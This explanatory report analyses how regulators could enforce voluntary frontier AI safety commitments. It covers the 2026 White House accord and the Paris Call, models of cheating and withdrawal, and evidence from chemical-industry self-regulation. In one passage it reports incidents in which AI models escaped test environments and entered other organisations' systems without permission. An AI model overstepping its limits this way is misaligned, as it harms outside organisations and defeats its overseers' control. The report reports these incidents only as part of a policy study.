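# Enforcing frontier AI safety commitments against developers who refuse to join, cheat or withdraw

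## What frontier developers have promised, and who has not signed

Frontier AI safety commitments are public promises by the companies that build the most capable AI models. The companies promise to test their models for severe dangers, protect them from theft and misuse, and let outsiders check the work. Governments have collected several sets of these promises since July 2023, at summits and at White House meetings, and in the United States they largely take the place of legislation. There is no legal penalty for breaking them. Some developers never signed, some signed but did not do all they had promised, and some later weakened their commitments. A regulator that wants to make the promises binding has to deal with all of these firms without putting those that kept their promises at a disadvantage.

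### The terms

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. A voluntary commitment is a safety promise that a developer makes publicly without being legally required to. In Seoul in May 2024, for example, sixteen companies promised to publish their plans for handling severe risks. Developers that have formally joined a set of commitments are its signatories, and those that could have joined but did not are its non-signatories. Google is a signatory of the White House accord of September 2026. Microsoft is a non-signatory, although its chief executive attended the lunch where other executives agreed on the accord.

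Several of the promises depend on a safety framework, a published document in which a developer explains how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

A defector is a signatory that breaks its promise while remaining a member. In 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twenty companies that had promised in the Seoul commitments to publish a safety framework and twelve that had published one, so at least eight signatories had yet to keep their promise. A developer withdraws when it openly leaves a commitment or rewrites it to demand less. OpenAI did the latter in April 2025, when it revised its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk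 model without comparable safeguards.

### The promises before the accord

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from seven American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, they promised to test the security of new models internally and externally before release, guard the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Officials presented this as a first step, saying in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* that an executive order would follow and that the administration would pursue bipartisan legislation. Eight more companies joined two months later, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

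The executive order came in October 2023, but President Trump scrapped it along with the Biden administration's other AI policies when he returned to office, a move the White House praises in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Congress never passed the legislation. The promises were therefore left without the federal rules that officials had planned to build on them.

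Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Signatories from outside the United States include Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada, all of which have published safety frameworks, according to METR. Each signatory promised to name the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. Several later promises have no condition that requires a company to stop. But each Seoul signatory sets its own level, so two companies can keep the same promise while accepting very different risks.

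The United States later set up a more secretive arrangement. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order concerned mostly with cyber defence. In it he also told officials to develop classified benchmarks for AI models, according to the summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The order led to a voluntary scheme for the government to test frontier models before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House in early August to settle how it would work. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government kept the resulting rules private, which annoyed smaller developers.

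Advocacy groups objected too. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. Secrecy is particularly damaging to a voluntary scheme, because developers that were not part of the discussions cannot meet a standard they have not read, and customers cannot tell whether the participants are meeting it.

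### The White House accord

The accord of September 2026 followed a summer of incidents in which AI models entered computer systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists disclosures from three of the companies that later signed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems. Meta and OpenAI had reported incidents in which models reached beyond their tests.

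The industry wrote much of the text itself. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, and circulated a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch on 29 September, according to press accounts gathered by Stan (2026) in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and administration officials helped shape the text.

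Six executives signed alongside Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

The document consists of one page of text and one of signatures. It goes by two names, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI) and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Its wording, most of which appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

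1. The company runs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they do what their makers intend) during training and after release. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they have to stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and sees that the company fixes any problems.
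3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether they work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The phrase "as intended" weakens the accord because the company decides what it intends. The accord sets no limit on a model's risk and lists no tests that a model must pass, so an auditor could give a clean report to a company whose minimal controls work exactly as designed. That report would go to the board committee, and none of the four steps requires the company to publish it or send a copy to any government. The accord is stronger on auditing than the Seoul commitments, which leave outside evaluation largely to the company's judgement, but it has no equivalent of their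 promise to hold a model back.

The government announced no mechanism for enforcing the accord's four steps, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that deceive their customers. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort, and that the companies were already taking some of the listed measures or had promised them before.

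The signatories left room for legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." They said they would carry out the steps whether or not anyone required it. This doesn't commit them to support a bill, but it should make it harder for these six companies to argue later that an audit requirement is unworkable in principle. A legislator could reasonably start from the four steps as common ground. The politics were less promising in September, when Trump opposed federal legislation and Johnson said that technological change had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete.

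Opinion on the accord split roughly between those who trust self-regulation and those who do not. At the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards an industry standard, but noted that it left other questions of frontier governance open. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, drily summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

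The accord had no timetable until December. The administration's AI task force then agreed dates with the six companies at a meeting. The task force is called the Super Intelligence Force and is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House published the dates on 3 December, and *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" to convene the independent board committee to review compliance.

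Dates make a promise easier to check. A company that has hired no auditor by 1 January has clearly missed its deadline. But the dates cover only modest steps, and the companies have not set a deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The deadline for hiring an auditor also falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so an auditor who starts on time may at first have little more than a roadmap to audit against. The pledges remain voluntary, and the dates apply only to the six companies that signed.

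### The Paris Call and the pattern of signatures

Six weeks after the accord, on 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. So did France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but agreed no shared limits on risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Macron described three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, faster sharing of warnings after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the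 United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta.

The Dumfries House Principles followed in December 2026. The table compares the four earlier promises.

| Promise | What it asks of a developer | Who signed, and who stayed out | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Security testing before release, protection of model weights, marking of AI-generated content | Seven companies in July 2023, eight more that September | No penalty |
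| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | A published safety framework, a stated level of intolerable risk, and no development or deployment above it | Sixteen companies at the summit, four more later | No penalty |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an external auditor, a board committee | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. Microsoft and Amazon attended and did not sign | No penalty; "morally binding" in Trump's words |
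| Paris Call, November 2026 | Shutdown mechanisms and outside testing | Ten companies and six countries signed. The United States took part and did not sign; Google, Meta and China did not sign either | No penalty |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Washington accord and the Paris Call. Google and Meta signed only the accord, Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, and Amazon signed neither, although it had joined both earlier sets of commitments. A missing signature is therefore poor evidence that a developer is careless. Microsoft has published its own safety framework, and it accepted outside testing under the Paris Call within weeks of staying out of the accord. A more useful category for regulators is the compliant firm, a developer that meets the safety standard whether or not it signed anything. But nobody can identify compliant firms without a common standard, and each of these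 texts leaves most of the standard to the developer. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models comes closer to a common standard because it is backed by a binding law, the AI Act.

### The regulator's problem

A company that takes the accord seriously has to pay an auditor, staff a team to look for problems, and sometimes hold back a product. On 28 September 2026, the day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. During such a halt, customers can buy from a competitor that may have made no safety promise.

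Under the present arrangements, a developer that has not signed bears none of these burdens unless it chooses to. One that signs and cheats avoids them as long as nobody looks closely, and one that withdraws can drop them by publishing a new document. The regulator's problem is that the burdens fall on the firms that keep their promises. Good intentions, customers' expectations and fear of a scandal still hold some firms to their word, but these pressures are weakest when a competitor is about to release a better model.

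## Work out what a developer gains by staying out, cheating or leaving

A developer that is offered a safety commitment can sign and comply, sign and cheat, or stay out. Its choice depends on six quantities:

- c is the cost of complying, which consists mostly of the income a developer gives up by releasing its models later.
- b is the benefit of membership, such as customers' trust or easier access to government contracts.
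- s is the burden that a regulator places on outsiders, such as extra inspections.
- F is the penalty for a member that the regulator finds to have cheated.
- p is the chance that the regulator punishes a member that cheats.
- q is the chance of a false sanction, a penalty imposed on a developer that in fact complied.

Only benefits that outsiders cannot share belong in b. In writing about the environmental codes of American trade associations, Nash pointed out that firms can enjoy many of an association's collective benefits, such as the results of its lobbying, without joining. If the White House accord leads Congress to postpone a stricter law, Microsoft and Amazon will benefit as much as the six signatories.

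### The two conditions

The payoffs below take as zero the position of a developer that has signed nothing, skips the safety work and suffers no consequences.

| Choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Sign and comply | b − c − qF |
| Sign and cheat | b − pF |
| Stay out and skip the safety work | −s |

The compliance condition is the requirement that a developer expects to lose more by cheating than it saves. Signing and complying has to pay at least as much as signing and cheating, so b − c − qF ≥ b − pF. The benefit of membership appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

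(p − q)F ≥ c.

Membership benefits therefore do not deter cheating if cheats receive them too. A penalty deters cheating only to the extent that cheating raises a developer's risk of punishment, which is the gap between p and q. If a regulator punished honest and dishonest members equally often, no fine would be large enough to deter cheating.

The participation condition is the requirement that a developer does at least as well by joining and complying as by staying out. That means b − c − qF ≥ −s, or

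b + s ≥ c + qF.

Members will cheat on a scheme that fails the compliance condition, and honest members will leave one that fails the participation condition. The White House accord carries no legal penalty, so F is only the harm a developer would suffer from a scandal. The accord also places no burden on outsiders.

### An illustrative developer

A hypothetical developer has yearly revenue of $50 billion and would gain $3 billion by skipping two months of safety work on a new model. The regulator punishes 30% of members that cheat and wrongly punishes 2% of those that comply. All these figures are illustrative.

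With c = 3, p = 0.30 and q = 0.02, the compliance condition is 0.28 × F ≥ 3. The penalty must therefore be at least about $10.7 billion, which is more than a fifth of the developer's yearly revenue and far above the fines in the EU's AI Act. With that penalty, an honest member expects to lose 2% of $10.7 billion, or about $0.2 billion, to false sanctions. The benefit of membership and the burden on outsiders must therefore be worth at least $3.2 billion together.

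Both results depend heavily on how well the regulator can tell a cheating firm from an honest one. The table holds the gain at $3 billion and varies the two probabilities.

| Chance of punishing a cheat (p) | Chance of a false sanction (q) | Smallest penalty that deters cheating | Smallest b + s that makes joining worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | $10.7 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 60% | 2% | $5.2 billion | $3.1 billion |
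| 10% | 2% | $37.5 billion | $3.75 billion |
| 30% | 10% | $15 billion | $4.5 billion |

Doubling the detection rate roughly halves the penalty needed to deter cheating. A regulator that catches only one cheat in ten would have to threaten a penalty of three quarters of a year's revenue, which few governments would do and few courts would uphold. Wrongly penalizing developers that comply weakens deterrence, because it narrows the gap between the expected penalties for cheating and complying. It also makes honest membership more expensive.

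This calculation counts a 30% chance of losing $10.7 billion as equal to a certain loss of $3.2 billion. A cautious board would probably fear the gamble more than the certain loss, so a smaller penalty might deter it. A developer close to bankruptcy would fear the gamble less, since it can't lose more than it owns.

### Why a larger fine on members can empty the scheme

Suppose membership is worth $1 billion to this developer and outsiders bear no burden, so b = 1 and s = 0. The next table shows, in billions of dollars, the effect of raising a penalty that applies only to members.

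| Penalty | Sign and comply | Sign and cheat | Stay out | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | 1.00 | 0 | Signs and cheats |
| 2 | −2.04 | 0.40 | 0 | Signs and cheats |
| 5 | −2.10 | −0.50 | 0 | Stays out |
| 11 | −2.22 | −2.30 | 0 | Stays out |

The developer never complies. Once the penalty passes about $3.3 billion, it stops pretending to comply and stays out. The amount of safety work has not changed, but the regulator might report a success because cheating among members has fallen to zero.

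Higher penalties can also drive out honest members. The participation condition limits the penalty to F ≤ (b + s − c)/q. If membership were worth $3.5 billion, the limit would be $25 billion, and any penalty between $10.7 billion, the minimum that deters cheating, and $25 billion would satisfy both conditions. If membership were worth $3.1 billion, the limit would be $5 billion, so no penalty could deter cheating without driving out honest members.

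Applying the standard to outsiders can make joining worthwhile. Suppose the law requires every frontier developer to do the safety work, and the regulator inspects and fines non-signatories as it does members. An outsider that skips the work expects to lose pF, so s = pF. The participation condition becomes b + pF ≥ c + qF, which holds whenever the compliance condition does, provided that membership isn't harmful. With a penalty of $11 billion, the developer in the last row of the table would sign, because it would expect to lose $3.3 billion by staying out and skipping the work, but only $2.2 billion by signing and complying.

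The regulator then no longer needs $3.2 billion of rewards to attract members, but it still needs a penalty large enough to deter cheating. It must also be able to enforce that penalty against the developer, which is harder when the developer is in another country.

Because a developer can withdraw, the participation condition must keep holding after it joins. Suppose membership is worth $3.5 billion, the penalty is $12 billion, and skipping the work would gain the developer $3 billion. Complying then pays about $0.3 billion more than staying out, so the developer joins. If a rival later announces a better model and the gain from an early release rises to $5 billion, complying pays $1.7 billion less than leaving. The developer then leaves when the commitment matters most.

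A member may also cheat first and leave when an investigation begins. If the regulator can't punish firms that have left, and half of the cheats that would have been punished escape by leaving, the chance of punishment, p, falls from 30% to 15% and the necessary penalty rises to about $23 billion. The regulator therefore has to be able to penalize a firm for its conduct during membership even after it leaves.

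### Hidden breaches and the value of wide membership

The conditions become more realistic if they include two effects of secret cheating. It may bring an extra gain, g, because the cheat builds a lead while the other members wait. It also has a cost, h, because the developer has to falsify records, keep its staff quiet and perhaps run the work on separate machines. The compliance condition becomes (p − q)F ≥ c + g − h. If the lead is worth an extra $1 billion and concealment costs $0.5 billion, the minimum penalty for the illustrative developer rises from $10.7 billion to $12.5 billion. A regulator can raise h directly, for example by protecting whistleblowers or requiring records that are difficult to forge.

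The benefit of membership, b, probably depends on who else has joined. A promise to delay a release is worth more when most rivals have made the same promise and someone has checked that they are keeping it. Suppose that b = 5k, in billions of dollars, where k is the share of the world's frontier AI capacity that is both inside the scheme and credibly verified. Full coverage is then worth $5 billion to each member. At a penalty of $12.5 billion, complying costs $3.25 billion including the risk of false sanctions, so joining is worthwhile only if k is at least 65%.

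One departure from such a scheme can lead to others. If developers with 70% of capacity have joined and one with 10% leaves, coverage drops to 60% and the others have a reason to leave too. A $1 billion burden on outsiders would lower the threshold to 45%, so the scheme would survive the departure. This calculation assumes a straight-line relation between coverage and benefit, and a single large developer may matter more than its share of capacity suggests. But it does show why a regulator should worry about the first few refusals, and why members add little if nobody has verified their compliance.

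### A simulated race between developers

This section has so far considered each developer's choice on its own. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models many developers that race against each other and copy whoever does best. It uses evolutionary game theory, a method from biology for studying how successful strategies spread through a population.

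1. Two developers compete to complete a project of about 100 steps. In every round each plays SAFE, which means taking the safety precautions, or UNSAFE, which means ignoring them.
2. SAFE costs 1 unit per round and moves the developer forward at speed 1. UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it forward at speed 1.5.
3. In every round the two developers share a market worth 4 units in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish takes a prize of 10,000 units, and they split it if they finish together.
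4. A developer that has ignored the precautions may suffer a disaster, in which case it loses everything it gained.

The speed advantage is plausible, because a developer that cuts two months of safety work from a six-month release cycle can release 1.5 times as often.

The simulated population has 100 developers. Each tends to imitate others that earn more, and occasionally one switches strategy at random. Han and colleagues calculate the share of time the population spends on each strategy at every level of disaster risk.

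The model's outcomes fall into three zones of risk. If everyone races unsafely, projects finish 1.5 times as fast and developers keep their winnings with a probability of one minus the risk. As a group, they do better than safe developers when 1.5 × (1 − risk) is greater than 1, which means a risk below about 33%. In this low-risk zone, unsafe racing is the desirable outcome in the model. Above about 78%, developers choose safety unprompted. Between 33% and 78% is a dilemma zone, where the group would do better if all were safe but unsafe racing spreads by imitation.

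An unconditional sanction slows down every developer that plays UNSAFE, whether or not it promised anything. When the sanction is strong and places little burden on whoever imposes it, it reduces unsafe racing in the dilemma zone but also in the low-risk zone, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. A regulator could avoid this by sanctioning only dangerous projects, but Han and colleagues doubt that anyone can estimate the risk of a new technology early enough.

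Their alternative is a commitment that two developers can make to each other before they race. It takes effect only if both agree, and a developer that stays out faces no sanction. This produces five strategies:

- AS-in commits and plays SAFE if the other developer has committed too, but otherwise plays UNSAFE. It never punishes anyone.
- AS-out does not commit and always plays SAFE.
- AU-in commits and then plays UNSAFE, which makes it a defector.
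- AU-out does not commit and plays UNSAFE openly.
- PS behaves like AS-in but also punishes a partner that breaks its word.

Punishment by a peer cuts the cheat's speed by 1 unit, from 1.5 to 0.5. It also slows the punisher, by 0.3 when punishment is efficient and by 1 when it is not. In a variant where an institution such as the EU or the United Nations punishes cheats, the PS strategy disappears and no developer has to slow itself down.

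When commitments are available, unsafe developers who stay out (AU-out) dominate at low risk, safe developers who punish cheats (PS) dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and safe developers who stay out (AS-out) dominate at higher risk. Unsafe racing becomes less common where it harms the group but persists where the group benefits from it. Results are similar when an institution does the punishing, though halving the sanction weakens the improvement in the dilemma zone. When peers punish inefficiently, some developers who commit and then race unsafely (AU-in) survive.

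*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares three regimes: no incentives, sanctions on all unsafe racing, and sanctions only on broken commitments. Sanctioning only broken commitments produces the highest welfare in the model.

### How well the race fits today's developers

A hundred identical imitators do not represent the frontier AI industry well, because it consists of a handful of very unequal companies. Han and colleagues say that versions with more than two developers in each race give the same qualitative results, but they leave commitments among larger groups to future work. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) also extends a two-company race of this kind to more companies. In its basic game, UNSAFE again beats SAFE in every round, because the accumulated risk causes losses only at the end.

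Inequality between developers may matter more than how many there are. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a leader and a follower, with a disaster that permanently ends the profits of both. In one arrangement it examines, the follower always races. The leader races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety or the follower catches up. When the two are level, both pause, unless their capabilities are already too far above the safety threshold, in which case both race. If followers in the real industry also have more to gain from speed, then c differs between developers, and a penalty that restrains the leader may be too small to restrain the others. Unequal connections between firms, however, can reduce the need for regulation. In simulations that Han describes, this happened in a network where a few developers had many more links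 than the rest, because private and collective interests conflicted less.

The prize is another doubtful assumption. At 10,000 units, it is 25 times the market's total payout over the 100 rounds, so a developer's payoff depends almost entirely on finishing first. In reality, frontier developers already earn billions while they compete, and several share the market. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing models concentrate on winner-takes-all races. It adds that development need not take this form where institutions favour cooperation, for instance through shared safety benchmarks or agreements to share extraordinary profits.

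The model's most serious weakness is that it counts only the developers' gains and losses and leaves out harm to the public. This is why it can classify a project with a 30% chance of disaster as one that nobody should discourage. If the model also counted public harm equal to the value of the prize for each disaster, the limit of the low-risk zone would fall from 33% to about 17%. It would fall to about 3% if the harm were nine times the prize.

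*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* offers a partial defence, which is that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and their immediate users. But in the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic's models entered the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests, which is evidence against relying on this defence.

The commitments in the model also differ from those developers have made. A developer that cheats in the model loses two thirds of its speed, whereas the White House accord has no sanction. The model's commitments also depend on a threat, since players using the AS-in and PS strategies race unsafely against anyone who refuses to commit. OpenAI added a mild version of that threat to its safety framework in April 2025, in a clause that lets it relax its requirements in response to a rival. In the model, the threat discourages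 refusal without harming outsiders, but carrying it out in reality would mean two dangerous AI models instead of one.

The work of Han and colleagues is therefore a weak argument against universal mandates, but it gives a good reason to avoid heavy penalties for every kind of risk-taking when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is. Legislators can respond by applying the mandate only to the most capable models and by requiring tests before requiring anyone to stop. Exempting developers that decline to sign would be much cruder, because refusing to sign doesn't show whether a model is safe.

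### Paying developers to join

A regulator can spend money on attracting members as well as on policing them. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2021) models an institution that splits a fixed budget per player between these two uses. One part rewards players for being willing to join an agreement, and the rest either rewards members that comply or punishes members that don't. The players face a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

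The only stable strategy that produced cooperation was to join, comply, and defect whenever the other player refused to join. Setting aside part of the budget for participation significantly raised cooperation. Rewarding compliance worked better than punishing cheats when the budget was large enough.

A reward for complying and an equal punishment for cheating widen the gap between the two options by the same amount. The reward also makes honest membership more attractive relative to staying out, so it helps with both conditions above, while punishment helps only with the compliance condition.

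In the model, the institution can see who has complied. The advantage shrinks when it can't. If a government pays $1 billion to every member it has not sanctioned, undetected cheats collect the money too, so the payment deters cheating only as much as adding $1 billion to the penalty would. For the illustrative developer, the minimum fine falls from $10.7 billion to $9.7 billion. The effect on participation is proportionally much larger, because the other rewards and burdens now need to be worth only $2.2 billion, down from $3.2 billion. Rewards are therefore a good way to attract members, but the institution still needs inspections to detect cheating.

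### What happened when chemical companies regulated themselves

Responsible Care, a programme launched by the American chemical industry's trade association in October 1989, is a real case in which membership brought benefits and cheating brought no penalty. It began five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careless firm's accidents harmed careful firms too.

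Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which procedures a company had to run but let it decide how far to cut its pollution. The White House accord has the same gap. Members assessed their own progress once a year and submitted the results, signed by their chief executive. No outsider had to check them. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

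King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which about 130 took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996. For each facility, they added up the toxic chemicals it reported releasing, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with the amount expected for a facility of its size and type.

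Larger, better-known and more specialised chemical firms were more likely to belong to the programme, which makes sense because they had the most to lose from the industry's reputation. But so were firms that polluted more than others in their line of business. Economists call this adverse selection, in which a scheme that cannot screen its members attracts those with most to hide. A dirty firm gained more from membership because it could point to the programme after an accident, and it had to do little in return.

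In King and Lenox's main estimates, members then cut their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm only with itself over time, and they advised caution about claiming that the programme had done harm. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half during the period. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. One possible reason is that campaigners turned their attention to firms outside the programme.

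Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, identifies two problems with these estimates. The main estimates do not correct for firms choosing whether to join. The comparison of each firm with itself relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, and on unreliable production data. The paper instead predicts membership from factors that should not directly affect a given plant's pollution, such as conditions at the owner's other plants and whether the owner belonged to the association before the programme began.

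*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covers 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It found that membership in a self-regulation programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, in a period when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. This looks like moral hazard, in which a firm takes less care because membership shields it from blame. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the working paper version's main estimates, which measured pollution per employee, showed no significant change. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

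*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found, by contrast, that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by 69.3%, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. Matching similar plants instead gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The programme may have had opposite effects on accidents and steady chemical releases because an explosion destroys a company's own property and makes the news, whereas a steady release mostly harms other people and attracts little notice. If the same holds for AI, voluntary promises should work better against failures that embarrass the developer than against slow or hidden harm to outsiders.

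In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King recalled that the association eventually responded to his research with Michael Lenox by introducing third-party verification and a system for disciplining members, and he saw early signs of improvement. Studies with more years of data have been less encouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification, which became mandatory in 2005, had no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either.

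These results give reason to doubt that the White House accord's external auditors will be enough by themselves. An auditor raises p, the chance that somebody notices a breach, but the compliance condition multiplies p by the penalty, F, so a higher p achieves little while F remains close to zero. The nuclear power industry had a more effective arrangement. Its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, could take its findings to the government's nuclear regulator. According to King and Lenox, it did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

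Trade associations can rarely punish members more severely than by expelling them. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, explains that antitrust law prevents them from fining or boycotting competitors, and that a member can escape any punishment by resigning. Expulsion still has some value. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes and found that those that had expelled members avoided attracting the worst polluters.

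But an expelled firm loses only the benefit of membership and takes on whatever burden outsiders bear, so F cannot be larger than b + s. To deter the illustrative developer from cheating, b + s would have to be worth $10.7 billion, which is more than three times what it takes to persuade the same developer to join, and few clubs are worth that much to their members. Lenox concludes that a government could solve the problem of firms that stay outside by imposing the industry's standard on all of them, but this would no longer be self-regulation.

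## Choose a legal basis that binds signatories and non-signatories alike

A government can turn a safety promise into a legal duty, even for developers that never made the promise, by requiring every large developer to publish and follow a safety framework or by writing the promise into one national standard. It can also sue a company that breaks its promise for deceiving customers, or sign a contract with it, but these methods mostly reach firms that chose to make a promise. This limit matters because a penalty that falls only on members can lead them to withdraw.

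### State laws that make developers follow their own frameworks

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act made it compulsory to publish a safety framework, which was the main promise of the Seoul commitments. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025).

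SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a report when they release such a model. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A developer counts as large if its revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The framework must describe how the developer uses national and international standards, assesses whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and reduces that risk. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,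 or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. California's attorney general enforces the law by seeking civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025).

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that the final version uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger. Unlike SB 53, it doesn't protect whistleblowers. New York's attorney general can sue developers, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees them.

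Both laws apply to developers regardless of what they have signed. Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the White House accord, but both earn far more than $500 million a year, so each must publish and follow a framework if it trains a model above the computing threshold. If either ignores its framework, the attorney general can sue it on the same terms as a signatory.

The computing threshold leaves a gap, because a developer that finds a way to train an equally dangerous model with less computing could stay below it. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10²⁶ operations, made by xAI and OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The list probably understates the laws' reach, because developers seldom disclose how much computing they use and newer models tend to use more.

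The larger weakness is that each firm writes its own standard. SB 53 lists the topics that a framework must cover but doesn't set a level of safety for any of them. Suppose the illustrative developer, which would gain $3 billion by skipping two months of safety work, publishes a framework that requires only two weeks. If the gain builds up evenly over the two months, complying costs about $0.7 billion, and the developer keeps the other $2.3 billion without breaking the law. The penalty needed to deter cheating also falls, from $10.7 billion to about $2.5 billion, so the law looks easier to enforce even though the developer can skip most of the safety work.

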